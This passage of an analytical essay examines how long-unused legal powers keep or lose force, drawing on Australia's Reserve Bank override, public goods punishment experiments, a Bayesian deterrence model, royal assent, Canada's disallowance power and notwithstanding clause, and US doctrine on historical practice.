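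Lohmann found that overriding the central banker should be difficult but possible. If the government can do it with no difficulty, the banker has to do whatever the government wants and the original inflation problem returns. A banker who is too hard to override ignores the government even in a disaster. A slow and embarrassing procedure can therefore be a deliberate part of the design, since it discourages the government from overriding the banker over small disagreements but still allows it over large ones.

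The prediction that the government will never use the override depends on both sides knowing how severe the shock is and what an override would cost. Suppose the banker thinks the cost is 8 when it is really 2. If *x* is 12, the banker will set 4 and the government will override. In this model, an override shows that somebody misjudged the other side. Many years without one may mean that both sides judged well, or only that the shocks were mild.

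### The Australian Treasurer's power over the Reserve Bank

Australia has had an override of this kind for decades. It grew out of a dispute in the early 1930s, when the Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to expand spending during the Depression. The chairman of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government the money, and the government could not force him to. Governments later acquired a veto. According to the pensioners' group CPSA, in *Section 11 keeps the Reserve Bank's economic wizardry in check*, Robert Menzies kept it when his government created the present Reserve Bank in 1959.

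Section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) sets out the procedure. If the government and one of the bank's boards disagree about whether a policy serves the Australian people, the Treasurer and the board must first try to reach agreement. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement, and the Treasurer may then recommend an order to the Governor-General. The Governor-General makes the order on ministers' advice, so this is an override right of the government, not a reserve power. The Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy in the order, and the board must carry it out. Each house of Parliament must receive the order, the government's statement and the board's statement within 15 sitting days.

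The Senate Economics Legislation Committee confirms in the *Introduction* to its 2024 report on the bank that no government has ever used section 11. The Australian Citizens Party, a minor party that campaigned to keep the power, says in *Parliament, senior experts rally to defend public power over RBA* that governments considered using it twice, once in the late 1980s, when Paul Keating was part of a push to raise interest rates. If that partisan account is right, the Keating case is an exception to the usual assumption that politicians would use the power only to make borrowing cheaper.

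In April 2023 the Australian government published a review of the Reserve Bank by Carolyn Wilkins, Renée Fry-McKibbin and Gordon de Brouwer. The Australian Treasury's *Reserve Bank of Australia review* summarizes their report. The panel wanted Parliament to repeal the government's power to override the bank. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* quotes the panel's two main reasons: no government had used the power, and as long as it stayed in the law, ministers might damage the bank's independence by using it or threatening to.

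These reasons do not fit together well. If a threat to use section 11 could change the bank's decisions, the power has force, and its disuse is not evidence that it is unnecessary. The second reason is the better one. De Brouwer developed it before the Senate committee, arguing that the bank has to make difficult decisions in a heated political environment and that setting ministers directly against it is unhealthy. Parliament could still overrule the bank by passing a law. According to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Views on the bill*, a Treasury official added that governments in Japan, Sweden and the United States have no such power over their central banks.

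Ian Macfarlane, who governed the bank from 1996 to 2006, gave the most direct evidence that the power had mattered. He told senators that the bank's senior staff had talked about section 11 a lot and that it was "definitely on people's minds". The economist Steven Hamilton also thought that a power could play a role without being used. Macfarlane's testimony is the kind that Friedrich's rule requires, but he did not name an interest rate decision that the bank made differently because of the power.

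Macfarlane put more weight on the procedure's effect on governments. A Treasurer who overrules the bank has to publish the disagreement and take the blame for what follows, so he was not surprised that nobody had done it. In a 1996 joint statement, the government and the bank also called the procedures politically demanding and said they reinforced the bank's independence. In Lohmann's terms, *c* is high, so the bank can ignore the government's wishes over a wide range. Her model would predict years of disuse, but the power would also have gone unused if section 11 made no difference and the two sides had never disagreed badly enough to invoke it.

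The defenders also considered what would happen without section 11. Bernie Fraser, Macfarlane's predecessor, called it a "safety valve" in a submission quoted in Johnston's *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay*, and expected other ways of limiting the bank's independence to replace it. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, expected private pressure on board members. His colleague Grudnoff (2024) also opposed repeal in *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)*. Peter Costello, Treasurer from 1996 to 2007, pointed out that a Parliament legislating in a crisis might leave out the existing restrictions. The current governor, Michele Bullock, said she was "agnostic".

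In November 2023 the government introduced a bill to repeal the override, but neither the opposition nor the Greens would support it. Johnston's *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms* reports that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, then offered to keep the power but limit it. HR Career's *Deal made on RBA changes* quotes the limit as "emergency circumstances and not just differences of opinion".

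The law that Parliament finally passed contains no such limit. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024*, in force since 1 March 2025, keeps the override. It repeals only the first subsection of section 11, which required the boards to keep the government informed, and moves that duty to a new section. Under the Act, members of the new Monetary Policy Board are not subject to direction from anyone, including the government, but this is "subject to this Act", so an order under section 11 would still bind them. The Greens also saved a second disused power, which lets the Reserve Bank direct how private banks lend. The review had recommended abolishing it because the Reserve Bank had not used it since losing its supervisory role in 1998.

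During the negotiations the Greens had also called on Chalmers to use section 11 to force the bank to cut interest rates. Labor agreed to keep the power but not to use it, as InDaily reported in *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024). The Greens could see this as a failure to act when needed. Most of the power's other defenders would disagree, because they wanted it for a conflict that might arise once or twice a century rather than an ordinary argument over rates.

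### Punishment in the laboratory

Nobody can rerun Australian monetary policy without section 11 to see what changes, but experimenters can run public goods games with and without fines. In these games, players choose how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared project that benefits everyone, so each player is tempted to let the others pay. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to fine one another, and found that they fined free riders heavily even when they had nothing to gain from it. In early experiments by the same two economists, the mere possibility of a fine raised contributions immediately. Players contributed slightly over half of their money without punishment and close to 60 percent with it, and the difference grew over the following rounds.

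Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton then asked whether the benefits of punishment outlast its costs. For *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008) they put 207 people into groups of three that stayed together for either 10 or 50 rounds. Players could punish each other in only some of the groups. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could keep them, at a value of 1 each, or contribute them, which gave all three members 0.5 per token. Each player earned 30 if all three contributed everything, but a player who kept everything while the other two contributed everything earned 40.

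In the groups with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. The free rider in this example gains 10 tokens by not contributing but loses 12 if the other two spend 4 between them, so they can make free riding unprofitable.

Over 10 rounds, punishment raised contributions but did not leave the players better off, because the fines and the cost of imposing them used up the gains. Over 50 rounds, the players did end up better off. The costs outweighed the gains for roughly the first ten rounds, while players were still learning what the others would tolerate, but after that contributions stayed high and spending on punishment fell close to zero. Reason quotes the researchers' conclusion that the costs of punishment "become negligible" in the long run.

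The power still mattered in the later rounds of the long game, when hardly anyone used it. Groups without it contributed much less, although they had the same stakes and the same number of rounds. Players had used the power often in the early rounds, so those who cooperated in round 40 had seen it work, whereas people subject to a new power that nobody has used have not.

Cooperation broke down at the end of the game. According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, some players tried to get away with not cooperating, and others punished without fear of retaliation. Gächter thinks this has little bearing on real life, where people seldom know which meeting will be their last. But it is relevant to officials who are about to leave office, because they have less to lose from a later reaction.

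The threat of punishment can work even when players do not see anyone punished. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak hid all punishments until players had finished ten rounds. Players knew that others could fine them but did not find out whether anyone had, and contributions still held up. For ten rounds at least, players' expectations about one another were enough to sustain contributions, and they did not take the absence of visible punishment as a sign that nobody was punishing.

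A player can punish for a small sum in every round, but dismissing a government is drastic, and a head of state may have only one chance to do it in a career. The targets of a dismissal can also retaliate, as Labor did against Kerr after 1975. When Engelmann and Nikiforakis let players retaliate in a 30-round game, gains in cooperation were harder to turn into higher earnings. Punishment raised earnings when players could not retaliate, as in the 2008 experiment, but not when they could.

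Punishment can also hit the wrong people. In the same year, Gächter and other colleagues compared players in 16 societies and found that in some of them people often fined those who had contributed generously. People have less reason to stay within a limit if doing so does not protect them. If the holder also acts against people who have stayed within the limit, with probability *q*, the deterrence threshold rises from *g*/(*g* + *L*) to (*g* + *qL*)/(*g* + *L*). With *g* = 1, *L* = 4 and *q* = 0.1, it rises from 0.2 to 0.28. A holder who acts rarely but accurately can therefore deter more than one who acts often and carelessly.

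### When silence is a sign of weakness

A passed-over occasion is a situation that plainly called for the power but where the holder did not use it. Each one gives people a reason to think the holder may never act. The following example uses invented numbers to show how quickly such doubts can grow.

People initially believe there is a 0.8 chance that the holder is willing to use the power. A willing holder acts on half of all occasions, because some occasions look doubtful or come at a bad time. An unwilling holder never acts. So the chance that the holder will act on the next occasion is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which is twice the threshold of 0.2.

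Then an occasion comes and the holder does nothing. A willing holder would have done nothing half the time, and an unwilling one would certainly have done nothing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the holder is willing is now

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67,

and the chance of action next time is half of that, or 0.33. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

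| Passed-over occasions | Chance that the holder is willing | Chance that the holder acts next time | Does the power still deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |

The first two times the holder fails to act, nothing visibly changes. People whose threshold is 0.2 keep holding back, and the holder may conclude that inaction was harmless. After the third time, they all stop holding back at once.

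With a 0.40 chance that the holder would act, people with a threshold of 0.2 would not have created the first occasion. Only someone with more to gain would have, such as the person above whose *g* and *L* are both 4 and whose threshold is 0.5. The people with the most to gain test the holder first, and everyone else learns from how the holder responds.

A larger penalty makes deterrence last only a little longer. If *L* is 19 instead of 4, the threshold drops to 0.05, and deterrence lasts until the sixth occasion the holder passes over instead of the third. Using the power once does far more, because only a willing holder ever acts. One use removes all doubt about willingness and raises the chance of action next time to 0.50, however many occasions the holder has passed over.

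However, that gain applies only to the holder who acted. How prime ministers should expect Kerr's successors to behave depends on whether his success impressed those successors more than his isolation afterwards.

Fraser's warning to Kerr that failing to use the reserve power would destroy it forever looks exaggerated by this calculation. One omission lowers the chance that the holder is willing to act from 0.40 to 0.33. The chance would fall to zero only if everyone agreed that a willing holder was certain to act, because inaction would then prove the holder unwilling. In 1975 even the lawyers disagreed about whether Kerr ought to act, so people could have attributed his inaction to doubt or patience.

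A holder with a reputation for reliability has more to lose from a single lapse. Suppose a willing holder acts on nine occasions out of ten. The chance that the holder will act starts at 0.72, then falls to 0.26 after one failure to act and to 0.03 after two. Deterrence is much stronger at first, but it now fails at the second omission.

### Disuse without an occasion and disuse despite one

If no occasion to use the power arises, a willing holder and an unwilling one behave in the same way, so people learn nothing from their inaction. The chance of action is still 0.40 after one year or thirty. Staff may forget how to carry out the power, and using it may come to have greater drawbacks, but disuse alone is not evidence of either. So the number of occasions the holder has passed over since the last use matters much more than the time since then, which is the figure people usually quote.

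Replacing the holder changes this, because people have to form a new view of the newcomer. If they again put the chance that the holder is willing to use the power at 0.8, the old holder's omissions no longer count and deterrence recovers. They may put the chance much lower if the person the power is meant to restrain chose the new holder. Whitlam chose Kerr, for example, and Kerr believed Whitlam thought him too weak to act. People may also attribute the earlier inaction to the office, for instance because its legal advisers always counsel against using the power, and then the old holder's omissions still count when they judge the newcomer.

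Section 11 has gone unused mostly because there has been no occasion to use it. The bank and the government have often disagreed, but neither has described a conflict as serious as the one in the 1930s. Canada's power of disallowance, which lets the federal government annul provincial laws, is closer to a power that goes unused even when occasions arise. The date of last use is not enough to tell these two situations apart.

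Real cases are hard to sort in this way because outsiders often do not know what the holder did, as with Dunstan's forced resignation in Victoria in 1945. A private warning that works is even harder to detect. A holder may also fail to use a power because they did not know that someone had overstepped. That is little evidence that they are unwilling to use it, but it suggests that the next person to overstep may also go unnoticed.

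People who want to overstep can exploit the word "plainly" by moving in small steps. Suppose a willing holder would act on only one small step in twenty. The chance that the holder stops any given step is then 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If the gain and the loss from a small step are both a tenth of the original figures, the threshold is still 0.2, so the power does not deter small steps even at the start. The holder's silence after each step barely changes anyone's view of the holder, because even a willing holder would probably have let it go. After enough steps, the other side may be far beyond the original limit without creating a passed-over occasion.

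## How disuse can turn into a rule against use

When the holder of a power repeatedly passes up chances to use it, people doubt that the holder ever will. A long-unused power can also weaken because people come to think that using it would be wrong. Even a willing head of state then faces ministers and voters who would treat a legal act as a breach of the constitution. By then, the habit of not using the power has become an obligation not to use it, which is called a constitutional convention. Lawyers disagree about how to recognize this change and who may declare that it has happened.

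### Habit and obligation

In *Conventions in Court*, Vermeule (2013) distinguishes conventions, which people follow because they feel obliged to, from mere regularities. The American president pardons a turkey every Thanksgiving, for example, but nobody sensible would be outraged if a president stopped. Vermeule divides the sense of obligation behind conventions into two kinds. An official with a thin sense of obligation follows a convention for fear of blame, retaliation or electoral defeat. One with a thick sense believes that political morality forbids breaking it, and in the extreme case it never occurs to them that they could.

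Both kinds of obligation can come to apply to the same power, one after the other. At first its holder leaves it alone for ordinary reasons, such as the lack of an occasion or the trouble it would cause. Other people then make plans that rely on its staying unused. They would lose out if the holder used it and would punish the holder for doing so, which gives the holder a new reason to avoid using it. Later holders learn from advisers and textbooks that nobody uses the power, and some conclude that using it would be wrong.

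Vermeule points out that an observer can hardly tell whether an official is holding back out of fear or on principle, because those who act out of fear will usually claim to be acting on principle. The difference matters in an emergency, when an official restrained by fear will use the power once the stakes are high enough, but one who has never thought of it as a real option may not.

### Royal assent and Jennings's test

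Ivor Jennings proposed testing for a convention by asking what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. He thought a single precedent with a good reason could be enough, but that a long string of precedents without a reason would prove nothing unless the people involved plainly felt bound. On this test, the length of time a power has gone unused is never decisive by itself.

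A British monarch last refused royal assent in 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a Scottish militia bill. Every monarch since has approved every bill that both houses passed and presented. Most of those approvals are weak evidence of a rule against refusal, since the monarch had no wish to refuse. Approvals of bills that a monarch disliked are stronger evidence. George IV detested the bill that let Catholics sit in Parliament, but he approved it in 1829.

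George V came closest to refusing assent. In 1913 and 1914 Conservatives urged him to withhold it from the bill giving Ireland its own parliament. Asquith told him that a tradition of two hundred years required the monarch to accept ministers' advice in the last resort. The King did not quite agree. In a letter drafted in July 1914, he took the view that he should refuse only on convincing evidence that doing so would avert a national disaster or at least calm the situation. He therefore felt bound by a rule, but one with an exception for emergencies, the only situation in which anybody would want the power. He approved the bill in September.

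The rule is justified on the ground that an unelected person should not defeat a law that elected members have passed, but three centuries of practice leave its content uncertain. Queen Anne's ministers had advised her to refuse the militia bill after news that a French fleet was heading for Scotland. Practice since then fits equally well with a rule that monarchs must approve whatever both houses pass and a rule that they must do whatever their ministers advise. These rules conflict only if Parliament passes a bill against the government's wishes. Parliament did so twice in 2019, to delay Britain's departure from the European Union, and lawyers disagreed about whether ministers could advise Elizabeth II to refuse assent. The ministers let both bills receive assent, so the question remains unresolved.

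Vermeule thinks Jennings was wrong to ask for a reason. He argues that people need rules because they disagree about reasons, so a test that requires a good reason assumes there is no disagreement. *A Theory of Constitutional Norms* gives principle a larger role, treating constitutional norms as practices that put abstract ideas such as the separation of powers into effect, much as table manners give content to politeness. Vermeule is probably right that a convention can exist without an agreed reason. But Jennings's question is still useful, as the bills of 2019 show, because when a case matches no precedent, people have little except the reason for a rule to tell them whether it applies.

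### Canada's power to disallow provincial laws

Canada's constitution of 1867 lets the federal government disallow, or annul, any provincial law. The lieutenant governor, who represents the Crown in a province, must send Ottawa a copy of each new law. The federal cabinet then has one year to disallow it through an order by the Governor General. Disallowance is therefore an override right of the cabinet. A related power, reservation, lets a lieutenant governor decline to approve a bill and leave the decision to Ottawa. Reservation is a reserve power when the lieutenant governor uses it without ministers' advice.

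Dalwood's *Original Powers*, a 2024 law blog post, reports the following counts from a 2014 article by the constitutional scholar Richard Albert. The yearly averages are calculated from those counts.

| Period | Provincial laws disallowed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1867–1896 | 65 | 2.2 |
| 1896–1920 | 31 | 1.3 |
| 1920–1943 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Since 1943 | 0 | 0 |

These add up to 112, but Green's *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's 'Anti-Religious Symbols' Act?* (2019) gives 121, which Dalwood repeats. Green relies on a 1955 study by Gérard La Forest, later a Supreme Court judge. La Forest counted 27 disallowances up to 1881 and 38 more up to 1896, for a total of 65, the same as Albert's. The lower total is therefore better supported, and 121 may be 112 with two digits swapped.

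The decline began while governments were still using the power, partly because the provinces fought back. In 1881 the government of John A. Macdonald, the first prime minister, disallowed an Ontario law that let loggers float timber through stretches of river that a rival firm had improved. The rival firm's owner was a prominent Conservative, like Macdonald. Ontario passed the law again after each disallowance until Ottawa gave way in 1884. Manitoba and British Columbia were frequent targets, and according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019), the power became a source of western discontent. Later prime ministers preferred to let the courts decide whether a province had gone beyond its powers. At this stage disuse mostly resulted from the political conflict that disallowance caused and the availability of the courts as a substitute.

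In 1935 Alberta elected a Social Credit government, which tried to take control of banking and credit. Ottawa began disallowing its laws, and Alberta disputed that the power to do so still existed. The Department of Justice Canada's *Memorandum on Dominion Power of Disallowance of Provincial Legislation* dates from October 1937, a few months before the Supreme Court took up the question. The Court ruled in 1938 that the power was still in force and limited only by the procedure in the constitution. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, leave to appeal was granted in May 1938 and the appeal was withdrawn in June, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

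Ottawa last disallowed a provincial law in 1943, when Alberta tried to stop "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, members of a communal religious group, from acquiring land. Green stresses that Ottawa objected because enemy aliens were a federal matter in wartime, not because the law was discriminatory. The case is therefore a weaker precedent than its facts suggest for people who want to revive disallowance to protect minorities.

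Reservation lasted longer. In 1961 the lieutenant governor of Saskatchewan unexpectedly reserved a bill about mining contracts. The federal cabinet could have let the bill lapse by doing nothing for a year, but it approved it. Nobody has used either power since.

Politicians have tried several times to remove both powers from the constitution. In *Constitutional Law*, a survey of legal developments from the early 1970s, Lysyk lists their repeal among the reforms under negotiation and says agreement "proved elusive". The Victoria Charter, a 1971 package of amendments, would have abolished both, but Quebec rejected it. The prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had offered to give up disallowance if the provinces accepted a charter of rights. He withdrew the offer ten years later when they insisted on the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature override some of those rights. The Charlottetown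 Accord would also have repealed both powers, but voters defeated it in 1992.

Either side can cite these failures as evidence. Trudeau's offer to give up the power could mean that he thought it was still worth bargaining over, or that he thought it had lost its force and he would lose nothing by conceding it. His withdrawal of the offer is better evidence. It suggests that the power still had some value to him, since he had little reason to keep something worthless.

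### Whether disallowance has lapsed

Albert argues that a constitutional provision can lose its binding force through "conscious sustained nonuse" and public repudiation by past and present political actors. He calls this constitutional desuetude. The words stay in the constitution, but the power becomes politically unusable. Long disuse leads people to expect it to continue, and Albert thinks those expectations eventually bind politicians by shaping what they regard as possible. But all the elements of his definition must be present, and he accepts that there is no desuetude without repudiation.

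There is good evidence that the disuse is conscious. The federal cabinet has one year to disallow a provincial law, and since 1943 every cabinet has let every deadline pass. Some of those laws were obvious candidates for disallowance. In 2019 Quebec banned some public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, and the columnist Andrew Coyne called on Ottawa to disallow the ban. The historian Christopher Moore (2022) later admitted that his first reaction was "Disallowance? Are you kidding me!", but he then began to see the force of the argument. His disbelief is a fair example of a thick obligation, and his second thoughts suggest that even a thick obligation can give way to a good reason.

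Repudiation is much harder to show. Green reports that in 1980 a Senate committee called the power exhausted and "incompatible with a genuine federation", and provincial governments have long maintained that it is spent. But neither senators nor provinces hold the power. James Ross Hurley, whom Green calls James Hurley Ross, concluded in a 1996 book that it survives. He reasoned that a convention needs the agreement of everyone it binds, and the federal government had consistently refused to agree. Trudeau had said in 1975 that he would use disallowance only in "rare cases", so he promised restraint while still claiming the power.

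Dalwood makes the same point about repudiation and adds the history of the constitutional negotiations. She argues that the governments that wrote the 1982 amendments deliberately kept disallowance as a check on the notwithstanding clause, since they had nearly abolished it once. The withdrawn offer supports her argument, although leaving an old clause in place takes less conviction than writing a new one. The Centre for Constitutional Studies also notes that the amendments left both powers intact, but expects nobody to use them except perhaps to stop a province from seceding illegally.

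Dalwood also objects to the idea of desuetude itself. She argues that no provision of a written constitution ever dies, because people who dislike current practice can appeal to the text. This argument does not establish her conclusion, since campaigners can appeal to an unused clause even if no cabinet would dare to apply it. Albert never denied that the clause remains on paper.

Peter Hogg, who wrote a standard textbook, thought convention had probably nullified disallowance because the power was incompatible with judicial review and democratic responsibility. Dalwood largely accepts this for laws that can be challenged in court, which she agrees it would be illegitimate to disallow. She wants the power used only when a province has invoked the notwithstanding clause to prevent such a challenge. Nearly everyone therefore accepts a convention against disallowing ordinary provincial laws.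 They disagree about whether it also covers laws that invoke the clause, which did not exist when the convention was forming, and eighty years of disuse cannot settle that. The same difficulty arose with royal assent in 2019.

By Albert's own test, the case that the disallowance power has lapsed completely is weak, because no federal government has given it up. His account works much better as a forecast that the power will stay unused. Green says that no federal government since the Second World War has seriously considered disallowing a law, and quotes a columnist who called disallowance "the nuclear option" because of the anger it would cause in Quebec.

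### Who decides that a power has lapsed

Courts seldom treat a rule as dead merely because nobody uses it, and English judges have long refused to do so. In 1818 a man accused of murder demanded trial by battle, a medieval procedure that had long gone unused, and the court held that he was entitled to it. His accuser declined to fight, and Parliament abolished the procedure the following year.

West Virginia is an exception. Its highest court accepts that a criminal law can lapse through disuse (desuetude), but only if people have broken it openly for a long time, the authorities have conspicuously failed to enforce it, and the conduct is not wrong in itself. A law that nobody has broken does not qualify, however old it is, because the authorities have not passed up any chance to enforce it.

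A court may also agree that a convention exists and still refuse to enforce it. Vermeule describes three positions on what judges should do. The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey held that courts should not concern themselves with conventions. Others want judges to enforce them like ordinary law. The prevailing view in Britain and the Commonwealth is that judges may recognize a convention, for instance to make sense of a statute, but should not enforce it. Vermeule defends this view as the least bad choice. He thinks judges should not turn conventions into law because conventions emerge from political struggle, without the deliberation and accountability that democratic lawmaking requires.

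The Supreme Court of Canada applied Jennings's test in 1981, when Trudeau wanted to ask the British Parliament to amend the constitution over the objections of most provinces. The Court found a convention that required substantial provincial consent, but held that Trudeau could legally go ahead without it. He went back to negotiate, so the ruling changed his conduct even though no court would have enforced the convention. In the same case the Court remarked that disallowance had "fallen into disuse" but was still legally available. In 1986 it attributed the disuse to the rise of the courts as "the ultimate umpires of the federal system".

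A year after the 1981 ruling, Quebec claimed that convention gave it a veto over constitutional amendments. It could point to proposals, including the Victoria Charter, that had failed when it refused consent. The Court rejected the claim because Quebec could not show that the other governments had accepted such a rule. This decision favours Hurley and Dalwood, since the federal government has never accepted that it may not disallow provincial laws.

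If a federal cabinet disallowed a law tomorrow, judges would therefore probably treat that law as void, even if they thought the cabinet had broken a convention. Disallowance seems to be legally valid and simple to carry out, but cabinets have become less willing to use it. Their willingness depends on how they expect voters and provinces to react.

A power lapses most clearly when its holder gives it up. Britain had the power to disallow Canadian federal laws and used it once, in 1873. Between 1926 and 1931, the British and dominion governments agreed that Britain would no longer do so without the Canadian cabinet's approval. In the 1940s Canada also stopped sending Britain copies of its laws. The constitution gives Britain two years to disallow a law, starting when it receives a copy, so that period can no longer begin. The clause remains in the constitution, but nobody argues that Britain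 could use it. Unlike in the provincial case, both sides agreed on the rule and then ended the routine the power relied on.

### American courts and long practice

In the United States, practice can change what the courts treat as law. The Constitution lets a president fill vacancies without the Senate's approval during a Senate "recess". In January 2012, Barack Obama appointed three members of the National Labor Relations Board during a three-day break between very short Senate sessions. Noel Canning, a soft-drink bottling company that had lost a case before the board, argued that the appointments were invalid.

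All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed with the company in 2014, but only four of them would have drastically narrowed the president's power. The other five relied on history. The text was ambiguous, but presidents had often made appointments during breaks within a session and had often filled posts that were already vacant when the break began, so the majority accepted both practices. It found almost no appointments during breaks of less than ten days, and because of that disuse it ruled that such breaks are normally too short. The majority left room for an exception in very unusual circumstances, such as a national catastrophe, much as George V had done with royal assent.

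Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the other four justices, complained that presidents were acquiring power by adverse possession, the rule under which someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough becomes its owner. Josh Blackman, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sees "use it or lose it" as the other side of the same approach, under which a government can gain a power it lacked by using it and lose one it had by not using it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected to the idea of losing power through disuse in a 2024 gun case, because it assumes that early legislatures used all the power they had. They may have left some laws unpassed because they saw no need for them or could not find a majority.

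In *Constitution by Convention*, Samuel Issacharoff and Trevor Morrison defend using government practice to interpret the constitution. They quote Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote in 1952 that established ways of governing cannot replace the constitution but do give meaning to its words. This view is attractive because the text is old, short and hard to amend, and officials need some settled way of working together. Saikrishna Prakash replies, in *Against Constitution by Convention*, that it amounts to letting politicians amend the constitution by "usurping powers no one ever plausibly gave them". He argues that officials are only temporary agents of the people and cannot enlarge their own authority by exceeding it.

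Prakash's objection is strongest when practice adds to officials' power. It is weaker against disuse, where officials give power up, but one generation of officials would still be giving away a power that belongs to their successors. The two-term custom restrained American presidents but did not take away their legal right to run again. George Washington retired after two terms, and for almost 150 years no president won a third. Franklin Roosevelt did in 1940, and nobody removed him from office for it. Americans had to amend the constitution in 1951 to make the limit binding.

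Ernest Young argues in *Our Prescriptive Judicial Power* that famous disputes such as *Noel Canning* give a distorted picture of how practice works. In the routine law of the federal courts, he argues, practice can establish authority without entrenching it, so later legislators remain free to change it. On this view, a power lost through disuse could be recovered by ordinary democratic means.

The effect of disuse also depends on how courts interpret silence. Most accounts give practice legal weight only if the branch it disadvantages has acquiesced. Bradley and Morrison (2012), in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers*, warn against inferring acquiescence too quickly from congressional inaction, because members of Congress often have little incentive to defend its powers, especially against a president of their own party. Gerhardt (2025) adds that accumulated practice can erode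 constitutional safeguards as well as clarify them. If a legislature fails to check the executive for long enough, courts may treat its weakness as consent.

### Using a power in order to keep it

If a power can be lost through disuse, its holder has a reason to use it even when there is no other reason to. Let *V* be the value of keeping the power, *h* the added risk of losing it by not using it now, and *k* the net harm of using it unnecessarily. A holder who cares only about these will use the power if *hV* is greater than *k*. With the invented values *V* = 100, *h* = 0.05 and *k* = 3, *hV* is 5, so the holder uses it. If powers never lapsed, *h* would be zero and the holder would wait.

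The longer a power has gone unused, the higher *h* is likely to be, at least until people regard the power as already lost, so the pressure to use it can grow each year even if the need for it has not changed. Fraser's warning to Kerr in 1975 was an example of this pressure. Courts create the same incentive when they treat disuse as evidence against a power, and so do legislatures when they repeal powers because nobody uses them, as the review of Australia's Reserve Bank proposed.

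Clear cases of using a power or right in order to preserve it are easier to find outside constitutional law. Since 1979 the United States has run a programme that sends warships through waters over which other countries claim more control than it recognizes, partly so that nobody can say it has accepted the claims. The owners of Rockefeller Center in New York have traditionally closed a private street there for one day a year to stop the public from acquiring a right to it. Dismissing a government or annulling a province's law does far more harm than closing a street for a day, and doing so needlessly may provoke a campaign to abolish the power that the holder wanted to preserve.

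Heads of state also have a personal reason not to use a power just to preserve it. Like Kerr, they may suffer for using it, while any benefit of preserving it goes to their successors. A cabinet defending its authority against the provinces, or a president against Congress, can expect to use the power again and so has more to gain from preserving it.

A holder may be able to protect a power by asserting it without using it. Girgis (2023) argues that American politicians who reject a court's reliance on practice need to show it in ways that judges can take into account later, and he reviews formal and informal means of doing so. If courts accepted such signals, Congress could object to a president's practice without staging a confrontation. But a politician risks far less by making a statement than by acting, so a statement is weaker evidence of willingness to use the power. Trudeau's remark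 about "rare cases" gave Hurley a good argument that no convention had formed, but the provinces had little reason to conclude from it that Trudeau would ever disallow one of their laws.

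## How dormant powers come back into use

Powers can still work after decades of disuse, and governments and officials have used several successfully since 2017. Canadian provinces used a constitutional override that governments outside Quebec had avoided for most of its existence. Ontario, however, had to repeal a law that relied on the override after tens of thousands of people defied it. Spain's government removed the leaders of a region, a British minister blocked a Scottish bill, and a lieutenant governor in Canada refused a premier an election.

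### Canada's notwithstanding clause

The notwithstanding clause, section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature override certain Charter rights by declaring that an act operates notwithstanding them. These include freedom of religion and expression, equality, and the rights of people accused of crimes. Courts then cannot strike the act down for breaching those rights. The clause does not cover language rights or democratic rights, such as voting and standing for election. A declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Since elections must take place at least every five years, voters have a chance to replace the government before the declaration comes up for renewal.

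The politicians who wrote the notwithstanding clause during the bargaining over the Charter in November 1981 never agreed that its use should be rare. Brosseau and Dodsworth (2024) recount in *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* that Pierre Trudeau let it cover fundamental freedoms only on condition that each use expire after five years. His justice minister, Jean Chrétien, called it a "safety valve" that legislatures would probably use only in uncontroversial cases. The western premiers who had insisted on the clause saw a broader role for it. In 1983 Peter Lougheed of Alberta told his legislature that it was meant for major matters of public policy, not just miscarriages of justice.

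Quebec had not accepted the 1982 constitution, and in protest it added the notwithstanding clause to all its existing laws and to every new one until 1985. In December 1988 the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French, and the province used the clause to keep the ban for outdoor signs. Anger over this elsewhere in Canada helped defeat the Meech Lake Accord, a set of amendments meant to win Quebec's consent to the constitution. When the override expired in 1993, Quebec dropped the ban and required only that French be the most prominent language on signs.

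After that, other governments mostly avoided the clause. The Angus Reid Institute (2023), a polling organization, counts 15 uses from 1982 to 1989 and only four from 1990 to 2017. Brosseau and Dodsworth find just three outside Quebec before 2018, and none achieved much. Yukon never brought its law into force. Saskatchewan protected a 1986 law ordering strikers back to work, but the courts later held that the law did not breach the Charter anyway. Alberta used the clause in 2000 to defend a definition of marriage, but that was a federal matter.

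Canadian governments also passed over clear occasions to use the notwithstanding clause. In 1998 the Supreme Court required Alberta to protect gay people from discrimination, and the premier, Ralph Klein, resisted calls to override the ruling. Earlier that year his government had proposed using the clause to limit compensation for people the province had forcibly sterilized, but it withdrew the bill almost at once after a public outcry.

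### Albert's forecast

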